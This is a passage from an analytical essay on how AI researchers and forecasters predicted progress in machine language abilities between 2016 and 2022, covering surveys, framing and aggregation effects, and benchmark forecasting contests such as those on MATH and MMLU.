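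So 2026, the date in the paper's abstract, is later than the typical answer in one framing and ten years earlier than the typical answer in the other. Grace and colleagues averaged the two framings because they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which gives more accurate forecasts. The date therefore shouldn't be read as the year when a typical researcher in 2016 expected machine-written essays. On the two curves above, the chance that such essays would be feasible by mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, was 52% or 16%, depending on which question the respondent saw.

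Averaging can also move the date within a single framing. Suppose three respondents give 50% dates of 5, 7 and 40 years away, and their curves have the same shape as the one fitted to 2, 7 and 15 years. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 9 years, later than the middle respondent's 7, because the third respondent's curve is still near zero. If the third date were 400 years away instead of 40, the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 9.6 years, while the average of the three dates would rise from 17 years to 137. Averaging curves therefore limits how much one very late answer can delay the combined date.

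The forecast dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median shape and median scale of the 2016 respondents' curves. They prefer this method because some evidence suggests that it produces more accurate forecasts, and because it is less sensitive to outliers. It moves the 50% date for the best-selling novel from 2049 to 2059. Adamczewski uses a different kind of median, but has very low confidence that it improves on the average. The choice of method probably matters less for tasks on which most respondents broadly agreed, but a difference of a few years between two published dates may come from the method alone.

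### All tasks and all jobs

The forecasts that were decades away came mostly from the general questions. In the aggregate forecast, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. Most respondents answered this question, and the rest answered one about **full automation of labor**, the point at which machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast for full automation reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138.

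| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 259 | 97 |
| Aggregate: 10% chance | 9 years | 20 years |
| Aggregate: 50% chance | 45 years | 122 years |
| Median time to a 50% chance, fixed probabilities | 40 years | 90 years |
| Median chance within 20 years, fixed years | 10% | 0.01% |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come somewhat earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Both questions came with instructions to disregard work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Yet the aggregate forecasts put full automation 77 years after HLMI. *Some survey results!* (Grace,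 2017) points to an even starker contrast in the fixed-years framing, where the median chance within 20 years differed by a factor of a thousand between the two questions.

Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may have been consistent. As a group, though, the researchers had no stable opinion about when machines would match people at everything.

Besides their definitions, the questions differed in two ways. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found the same gap in their 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future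 of AI* (2024), they suggested that either difference might contribute to it, but said that they did not know the cause.

The answers about individual jobs were also inconsistent. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent expected an even chance of automating truck driving in 10 years, retail sales in 13.5, surgery in 30 and AI research in 50. But the median for HLMI was 40 years, even though a machine that can do every task can do AI research. Mentioning a job, or a series of jobs, seems to have led respondents to give later dates.

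Grace remarks that it is unclear whether people answered the task questions, including those about language, more as they answered the question about HLMI or more as they answered those about occupations. She also warns against comparing a task with a similar-sounding job, which should be expected to take longer to automate. The 2024 date for ordinary translation is therefore very weak evidence of when respondents expected machines to replace translators.

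The HLMI forecasts also depended on whether the question fixed the probabilities or the years. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI a median of 40 years away, while those given fixed years put the median chance within 40 years at 30%. The organisers had meant to ask about 10, 20 and 50 years, as they did for the tasks, but a mistake in the questionnaire changed 50 to 40 for HLMI. One passage of the paper also prints 25 where the questionnaire has 20. In a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and region, respondents given fixed probabilities put HLMI about 30% fewer years away. The evidence for this in the 2016 data alone is modest (p = 0.044), but the effect recurred in later surveys. In 2023 the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% after 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other.

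Averaging the curves also gave an early 10% date for HLMI, nine years away in 2025. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent put the 10% point at 15 years, and in the fixed-years framing, the median chance within ten years was 1%. The early part of the aggregate curve therefore reflects a minority who thought HLMI might be close, and the medians are a better guide to what most experts believed.

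Even with these problems, the gap between the forecasts for the language tasks and for HLMI is too large to dismiss. In the aggregate forecast, eleven of the thirteen language tasks had a 50% chance of being achieved within about ten years, while HLMI took 45 years to reach the same chance. If the respondents had shared the view Tegmark remembers, that machines could not master language until people understood the brain, and had thought this understanding was decades away, they could not have given these dates for translation, essays and answering questions. They may still have pictured a separate program for each task, since none of the milestones required one system to do several of the others.

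### Asia, North America and the colleagues one remembers

The respondents disagreed widely about HLMI, and their forecasts differed most clearly by where they had studied. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years among those with an undergraduate degree from an Asian university, and within 74 years among those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years, almost the widest gap between any groups in the survey. The regional difference remained clear in the regression, whereas citations, seniority and gender had no detectable effect. Place of study was a proxy for where people came from, and many of the Asian-educated researchers were working outside Asia by 2016.

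The gap was much smaller for some concrete jobs. Asian-educated respondents expected truck driving to be automated in 10.2 years and North Americans in 10.6. The two groups were further apart on retail sales, at 10.0 and 20.2 years, and on full automation of labor, at 104 and 169 years.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional difference in their 2019 survey. By 2023 the difference had shrunk, with respondents educated in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. This comparison is not quite the same, though, because it groups Europeans and North Americans together.

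The 45-year figure for HLMI therefore combines the forecasts of groups with very different expectations, and a person's impression of what "most experts" thought would have depended on which experts they knew. If most of Tegmark's colleagues had studied in the United States, he was hearing from the group with the latest dates for HLMI. This could explain part of his memory of "decades", but it is only a guess. Grace and colleagues reported regional forecasts for HLMI and for jobs, but not for the language tasks, and the forecasts for truck driving show that groups that disagree about HLMI need not disagree about a specific task.

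Researchers were also poor judges of how far their colleagues agreed with them. According to Grace, more than half answered "not much" when asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher. The forecasts varied so widely that many of these respondents must have been wrong. Scientists who remember that most colleagues agreed with them, or that most disagreed, may be recalling an impression that was already wrong at the time.

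One part of the survey does fit the mood that Tegmark describes. The organisers asked what people misunderstood about AI when they worried about its future risks, and 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they thought most important. By AI Impacts' count, 13 of them wrote that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, and 10 that people overestimate what existing systems can do. Only two said that people overestimate the distance to strong AI. Those who answered may not be typical, but a visitor to a machine-learning conference in 2016 would probably have heard many more warnings against expecting too much of AI than too little.

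## The surveys of 2017 to 2019

Researchers ran three more surveys of expert opinion between 2017 and 2019, while language models were improving quickly. Walsh ran the first in early 2017, before the transformer, BERT or GPT-2 had appeared. The second survey questioned conference-goers in the summer of 2018, after the transformer but before the other two. The third took place in autumn 2019, after all three had appeared.

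### The transformer, BERT and GPT-2

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The recurrent networks of 2016 relied heavily on a running summary, which tended to lose details from early in a long sentence. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on all the others. The network weights every other word by how relevant it appears, and mixes the words' vectors in those proportions. In the sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, the vector for "it" can take most of its content from "trophy". The network also processes all the words at once during training, which makes it practical to use far more text. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above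 the best earlier system.

Researchers then combined the transformer with *pretraining*. Normally, people have to label thousands of examples before a program can learn a task, but pretraining uses ordinary text, which already contains the answers. The computer hides a word, has the network guess it, compares the guess with the real word, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to improve later guesses. It repeats this many millions of times. Grammar helps with some of the guesses, but completing "The capital of Norway is ..." also requires a fact. A network trained this way needs only a small number of labelled examples to learn a particular task.

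Google's BERT, published in October 2018, learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. After further training on questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 93.2 out of 100 on a widely used reading test, against 91.2 for people. The answer always appeared in the passage, so the test required reading rather than knowledge.

OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue any text it was given, and OpenAI published a fluent news story it wrote about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. But when its developers tested it on questions that people had typed into Google, without letting it look anything up, it got 4.1% right. OpenAI held back the largest version until November 2019, after most respondents to the 2019 survey had answered. Those respondents had seen a model that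 could write a convincing page but got few factual questions right, and the first scaling laws, which described how steadily such models improve with size, were still a few months away.

### Walsh's survey of 2017

Walsh ran his survey from 20 January to 5 February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's question and their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). His AI experts had published at two general AI conferences, and his roboticists had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. For comparison, he surveyed readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

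| Group | Replies to the survey | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' 50% dates are more than twenty years later than the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom found with the same question. Walsh had expected such a difference because of who had answered the earlier poll. The readers' date of 2039 was much closer to the earlier result. The experts' 90% dates are less reliable. The last year respondents could choose was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so a figure like 2109 depends on an assumption about "after 2100" that Walsh does not explain.

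These experts expected considerable change during those four decades. Walsh also gave them a list of 70 occupations and asked which were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The AI experts chose 31 on average, or 44% of the list. Respondents who predicted later dates for HLMI tended to choose fewer occupations. Walsh named natural language understanding, common-sense reasoning and handling objects among the fundamental areas in which machines still struggled, but he did not ask respondents when that would change.

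### One system or many

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer than other surveyors to asking about a single general-purpose program. In July and August 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two large general conferences in Stockholm, and at a conference in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies, 45 of them from Prague attendees.

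Their questions were about "human tasks", meaning everything people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then asked when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks at least as well as a typical human. In some questions any number of separate systems could divide the work, while in others one broadly capable system had to do it all. The table gives the median waits in years from 2018.

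| What machines can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of human tasks, separate systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of human tasks, separate systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of human tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of human tasks, separate systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of human tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Requiring a single system added 7.5 years to the median forecast for 90% of tasks but none to the median for 99%. These respondents therefore expected generality to take some extra time, but not decades. Their answers help in interpreting the milestone forecasts of 2016 and 2019, which allowed a separate program for each task. The comparison is rough, because 90% of paid tasks includes a great deal of physical work.

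The table has no row for a single system that does 50% of human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about one because they did "not envision a broadly capable AI system as being feasible" for only half the tasks. They assumed that a system general enough to do many kinds of work could do nearly all of it. GPT-4 could later write in many styles and on almost any subject, but it could not do physical work. Their reason for not asking suggests that in 2018 even specialists in AI forecasting did not picture a system with such broad but incomplete abilities.

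Attendees of the Prague meeting expected everything sooner than the other respondents did. Their median predicted waits for the single system that could do 90% of tasks were about half as long, after adjusting for job, region and gender. They were also more certain of their dates.

Many respondents seem to have been careless forecasters. Of the 157 who counted as experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one short-term event, such as the arrival of a certain type of self-driving car by 2021. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also showed them a chart on which the amount of computing used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. The combined forecast gave this trend a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten more years. That would mean 34 more doublings, a roughly 20-billion-fold increase, and no budget could have paid for that much computing.

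In answer to another question, about half the respondents (51.2%) thought that AI research would move at least twice as fast if everyone had unlimited computing power. People who thought the main obstacle was ignorance about the brain would have had little reason to give this answer, so it bears on Tegmark's memory that his colleagues were waiting for an explanation of the brain.

### The 2019 survey and high-level machine intelligence

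For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. Of these, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and 14 gave unusable answers, leaving 296. Most replied between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error had removed some questions for part of the sample, so others filled in a corrected version in March 2020, before GPT-3. As in 2016, the respondents were somewhat junior, with 33% still working on a PhD, compared with 20% of a sample of non-respondents.

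The new respondents were given an easier definition of HLMI than those of 2016. Machines now had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Despite the easier definition and great improvements in language models between the surveys, the combined forecast hardly changed. It gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecast by the same method, its 50% date was 2058, a difference well within what chance would produce.

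Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to the 352 people who answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. They saw the 2016 definition in the same framing as before. The panel's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. As far as Zhang and colleagues know, nobody had ever asked the same people twice for forecasts of AI progress.

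This change was not statistically significant. If one randomly swapped the labels "2016" and "2019" on the answers, a shift at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The detailed answers also show that it came from only one of the two framings:

| Panel members' median answers | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people): wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
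| Fixed years (22 people): chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed years: chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years: chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The fixed-probabilities group's median date moved slightly closer, from 2063 to 2059. The fixed-years group roughly halved its probabilities, even though each period now ended three years later, which should have raised them. The fixed-years group's fall is significant when tested alone (p = 0.026), but with 22 people and several tests to choose from, it is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. It is better evidence against the idea that BERT and GPT-2 had convinced researchers that HLMI was near.

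The framing also had a large effect on the new respondents, though the paper overstates it. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to predict the natural logarithm of each person's wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.570. They read this as a wait 57% shorter than in the fixed-years framing. But a difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so the coefficient has to be exponentiated:

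e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

The wait was 57% as long, or about 43% shorter. A person who would have said 60 years in the fixed-years framing would say about 34 in the other framing, rather than 26. Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage does little harm when it is small (−0.05 means 4.9% shorter), but is misleading when it is large. The paper also reports that people with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, but the coefficient implies about 38%. Zhang and colleagues add that none of these effects would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested. The framing effect is probably real, though, because it also appeared in 2016.

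### What had changed about the language tasks

Each new respondent also gave forecasts for three milestones. Zhang and colleagues kept 18 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and added a few new ones. They dropped five of the thirteen language tasks, including all three kinds of question answering, so the 2019 survey has forecasts for writing, translating and speaking, but none for general knowledge, which was GPT-2's main weakness.

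The definition of success also changed between the surveys. In 2016 a task only had to be "feasible" for a leading laboratory, whereas in 2019 someone had to have "achieved" it and "made [it] public". The new wording makes it easier to check whether a forecast came true, but it should lead to later dates, because a laboratory may not bother with a feasible task or may take a year over it. A forecast date that moved earlier between the surveys therefore suggests greater optimism, but one that moved later may reflect only the new wording.

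Zhang and colleagues found that the 50% date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 shared milestones. They combined the answers into one curve with the median shape and the median scale. They also published dates calculated by averaging the curves, as Grace and colleagues had done, and only seven of those 18 dates moved earlier. The table gives the 50% dates for the eight remaining language tasks, where 2025.5 means the middle of 2025.

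| Task | 2016, median curve | 2019, median curve | 2016, averaged curves | 2019, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.2 |
| Transcription | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | 2024.3 | 2025.0 |
| Ordinary translation | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | 2024.4 | 2025.8 |
| Phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | 2024.7 | 2026.2 |
| Essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | 2026.0 | 2026.3 |
| Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 2024.7 | 2027.6 |
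| Explaining game moves | 2033.1 | 2029.3 | 2026.6 | 2027.0 |
| Best-selling novel | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | 2049.5 | 2034.8 |

The two methods agree fairly well on the 2019 dates but often disagree about 2016. For Python code they are almost seven years apart, and here the median curve is hard to believe. In 2016 the median answer in both framings gave an even chance by 2026, ten years away, yet the median curve gives 2031. This can happen because the method takes the median of the curves' shapes and the median of their scales separately. The average wait on a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three respondents have curves with shape 1 and scale 6, shape 6 and scale 1, and shape 4 and scale 4. Their average waits are 6, 6 and 16 years. The median shape and median scale are both 4, so the combined curve has an average wait of 16 years, as long as the most pessimistic respondent's.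 The claim that researchers had become more optimistic about most milestones is therefore shaky. Among the language milestones, only reading aloud and the novel moved earlier by both methods.

The forecast for the novel changed greatly under both framings. With fixed probabilities, the median wait for an even chance fell from 30 years to 15. With fixed years, the median chance within ten years rose from 1% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances based on the transformer may be the reason, which is plausible because GPT-2 had just shown that a machine could write a page of fiction. But only 27 people answered this question in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the change was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Forecasts for two mathematical tasks also moved much earlier, by 29 years in the case of success in the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates. Language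 models had shown little mathematical ability by then, so some of the change may reflect more general optimism about tasks that had seemed remote in 2016.

The essay seems to have changed least, but its combined date hides two large movements in opposite directions. The task itself was harder in 2019. The machine now had to write a ten-page essay for a college history class, on a question such as how the industrial revolution affected farming in the United Kingdom, where the 2016 version had asked for a high-school essay of no stated length. The median answers for a 50% chance were:

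| Framing | 2016: school essay, feasible | 2019: college essay, achieved and made public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 2023 | 2029 |
| Fixed years | 2036 | 2024 |

A harder essay and a stricter standard would explain why the date in the fixed-probabilities framing moved later, but not why the other date moved twelve years earlier. One likely cause of the earlier date is that Zhang and colleagues changed the years in the question from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. People asked for a probability for the next five years may think harder about the near future or take the question as a hint that the event is close.

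Both groups were thinking in years rather than decades, but their answers imply very different chances of the college essay by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave a 5% chance within one year and 50% within five. A straight line between those answers gives about a one-in-three chance by March 2023. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent didn't expect the chance to reach even 10% for five years, until late 2024.

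The re-asked panel does not support a general rise in optimism either. In the fixed-probabilities framing, its members predicted longer waits for their milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). Nine of them had forecast ordinary translation in that framing, and their median estimate of the time until it had a 50% chance of being achieved rose from five years to ten, even though machine translation had improved in the meantime. The stricter wording may account for part of this increase.

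Respondents could also be unaware of work that was nearly finished. One milestone required a single type of system to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. The 2019 respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2024. Only five or six months after most of them had replied, DeepMind announced a system that Zhang and colleagues judged to have met the standard.

### Late dates for HLMI did not mean late dates for tasks

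Because the same people forecast both HLMI and milestones, Zhang and colleagues could check whether those who expected HLMI later also expected the milestones later. They should have if they believed that machines could not master particular skills until they had general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues compared people who had forecast the same milestone and found no significant relationship between the two dates across 782 forecasts by 266 respondents.

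They estimated a coefficient of 0.067, with both waits expressed as logarithms. On that estimate, someone who expected HLMI to take twice as long as a colleague did would expect a given milestone to take only about 5% longer (2^0.067 ≈ 1.05). The data are compatible with anything from 17% shorter to 31% longer, but not with twice as long.

This is the most direct evidence from the period against the view that Tegmark attributes to his colleagues. It covers all the milestones together, including laundry and video games, so the link could have been stronger for language alone. It also does not fit neatly with Walsh's finding that people who gave later HLMI dates expected machines to threaten fewer occupations. But an occupation is closer to HLMI than a single task is, and Walsh's trend includes the general readers, who differed from the experts on both questions. Among the 2019 respondents,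 a researcher's belief that human-level machines were fifty years off was almost no guide to when that researcher expected a machine to write an essay.

### Rodney Brooks and other individual forecasters

Survey results don't show how one person's forecasts fit together. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published a long list of forecasts, *My Dated Predictions*, on 1 January 2018. He thought that most people greatly overestimated the speed of progress, and he promised to score his list every New Year's Day until 2050. For many items he gave a "no earlier than" date, meaning that he expected the event not to happen before then but did not predict when it would.

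Several of Brooks's dates were decades away. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none in his lifetime that understood people as a six-year-old does. But he expected a program that could hold a conversation with long-term context, without falling into recognisable patterns, to be possible as a laboratory demonstration from 2023 and in general use from 2025. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022. It is debatable whether it met his description, because early versions could keep track of only a limited amount of text and had recognisable habits of style. If it did, his dates were a few weeks too late for the demonstration and about two years too late for general use.

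He also predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. In his January 2024 scorecard, he counted this as correct and named large language models as the new thing. That mark is generous, because large language models are a form of deep learning. He noted that their central idea was already in print when he made the forecast.

In the same year, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI when there would be at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, and reported the answers in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Eighteen of them gave a year, and the average was 2099. Only two let Ford publish their names with their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and Brooks said 2200. Brooks thus placed general intelligence almost two centuries away, but allowed that a laboratory might demonstrate good conversation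 in five years. Anyone who knew only his answer to Ford would have thought he believed machines were nowhere near mastering language.

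## Forecasts made while language models improved, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. It worked much like GPT-2 but was far larger, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. In November 2022, ChatGPT let people use a later version of the model through a chat window. From 2020 on, forecasters could watch a single program attempt many language tasks, which nobody who answered the 2016 survey had been able to do. Most of these later forecasters still underestimated progress over the next two years, although the dates they predicted for language tasks were too late by years rather than decades.

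### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. They included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students.

An invented example of a MATH problem is: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? Fifty are divisible by 2, twenty by 5 and ten by both, so the answer is 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. The model has to produce "40" without a list of options, so guessing rarely works, and one mistake in the working usually makes the answer wrong. The researchers who made MATH tried it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence. When the researchers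 published it in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%. They found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, recruited 60 to 70 participants. They gave a probability distribution for the best published score on each benchmark as of the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their central forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

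| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, found that the MATH and MMLU results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, outside their 90% ranges. The forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The other two results fell inside the 90% ranges. If the four forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5% (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³). They were not really independent, though, because a better language model raises the scores on both MATH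 and MMLU.

Measured in time, the same forecasters were off by about three years. They expected the MATH score to reach 52% by June 2025, but Google's model Minerva reached roughly that level in June 2022. That error is large for a four-year forecast but small compared with the decades in Tegmark's story.

Chance also affected the size of the miss on MATH, because Google published the Minerva result on the day for which the contestants had made their forecasts. By Steinhardt's later account, Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Had Google waited a day, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The miss is therefore good evidence that forecasters did not expect a jump this large, but its exact size means rather little. The MMLU result did not depend on this timing, since DeepMind's model Chinchilla had already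 reached 67.5% in March.

Steinhardt considered whether the contestants were bad at forecasting or had not tried hard enough. The prize money came to about $20 per question for the average participant, and the website limited how widely they could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside the 90% range without that limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile of his own forecast, so he would have given a score that high less than a 5% chance.

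A separate forecast makes bad software an even less likely explanation. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety used a tool that set no such limits, and gave a roughly three in four chance that the score in 2026 would be lower than the one models actually reached in June 2022.

One reader of Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have spread their probability much more widely, because people had tried very few models on MATH. The reader cited LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The reader admitted arguing from hindsight, but was right that a low score is weak evidence of difficulty when hardly anyone has worked on the problem.

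No machine-learning researchers are known to have registered comparable forecasts. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 greatly surprised him because he had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. He also thought he expected faster progress than the median researcher. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. From this he inferred that the median researcher would have done worse than the contestants. Although he recorded his own view before the result, his account of his colleagues' views is an impression, as Tegmark's is.

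### A second attempt in July 2022

Steinhardt encouraged researchers to write down their forecasts, and in July 2022 he published his own for June 2023. He and his research group had made them, including one for MMLU, in an hour-long exercise.

They started from the best MMLU score, Chinchilla's 67.5%. On the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57, Minerva scored 75% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model that combined the strengths of both would gain (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and three-quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points in a year, for a total of 85%. Adding up the improvements they could think of gave only about 79%. Steinhardt leaned towards 83%.

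He then allowed for the possibility that no laboratory would publish a better general model in time. Six papers since the start of 2019 had set new records across many language tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. So he moved some probability down to scores between 67.5% and 74.2%.

GPT-4's 86.4% landed at the 66th percentile of this forecast, and the best MATH score, 69.6%, landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast for that benchmark. Steinhardt (2023) acknowledges in *AI forecasting two years in* that two results are very few to judge by. A forecaster whose ranges were far too wide would also see most results land near the middle.

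He had correctly expected larger general-purpose models to drive most of the gain on MMLU, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data too. For MATH, he later attributed 8 points of the rise to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 to greater size, 4 to a better balance between size and data, and 2 to more data. He subtracted 1 point because the new model had seen less mathematical text than Minerva, which left about 18. Apart from the extra data and the 1-point loss, he had listed most of these sources beforehand, with plausible sizes.

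The users of Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, after being ten points too low the year before. When Steinhardt published his forecast, their median was 72.5%, which a laboratory could apparently have beaten by combining two existing models. Their question stayed open until August, so they had a month longer than Steinhardt.

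A participant in the Hypermind contest wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. What surprised outsiders in March 2023 was partly information that a laboratory already had.

### Forecasts of one general system

Forecasters on Metaculus also predicted when a single system would be able to pass the SAT (the American college entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences like those in Winograd's test, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. This question was similar to the one missing from the surveys of 2016 to 2019. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, traced the forecasts in Asterisk in June 2023.

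Before GPT-3, the combined forecast was 2055. After GPT-3 it dropped to 2033, then rose by about fifteen years for no reason that Alexander could find. It fell sharply again around April 2022. Commenters on the site attributed this drop to PaLM, a Google language model whose results indicated that performance would keep rising with more computing power. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then hardly changed the forecast. If the mid-2023 forecast was right, the one from three years before had been about 25 years too late.

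This forecast is better evidence for "decades away" than any of the language milestones in the expert surveys, because it concerns one system with many abilities. It has three weaknesses as support for Tegmark. Metaculus users are forecasting enthusiasts, not necessarily AI researchers. The question required more than GPT-4's abilities, since GPT-4 was not a system for playing video games and made mistakes that a determined judge in a Turing test could exploit. And the forecast gave only a 50% chance of such a system by 2055. Still, just before GPT-3, people who followed AI closely and lost points for bad forecasts put a broadly capable system 35 years away. Soon after seeing GPT-3, they cut that estimate by two decades.

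Alexander also cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only past frequencies. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) next time. On Grilo's score, Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on AI questions. Alexander describes the advantage on AI as about half the overall advantage, though it is 70%. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have picked harder questions about it.

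Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid such swings by calculating a date. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when falling prices and growing budgets would make that much affordable. She estimated that human-level AI would arrive in 2052. Two years later she moved the date to about 2040 and gave four reasons. By Alexander's count, one and a half of them were that GPT was more impressive than she had expected.

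### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022, with almost identical questions. The organisers again wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML. They received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%, and only about 45 of the respondents had also answered in 2016. GPT-3 had been out for two years, and ChatGPT was released about three months after the survey closed.

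The table shows each survey's median date for a 50% chance that machines can do each language task, as listed by Alexander. The 2016 survey's dates come from the fixed-probabilities framing.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | +5.5 |
| Phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | +5 |
| School essay | 2023 | 2025 | +2 |
| Ordinary translation | 2023 | 2027 | +4 |
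| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | −1 |
| Transcription | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Reading aloud | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
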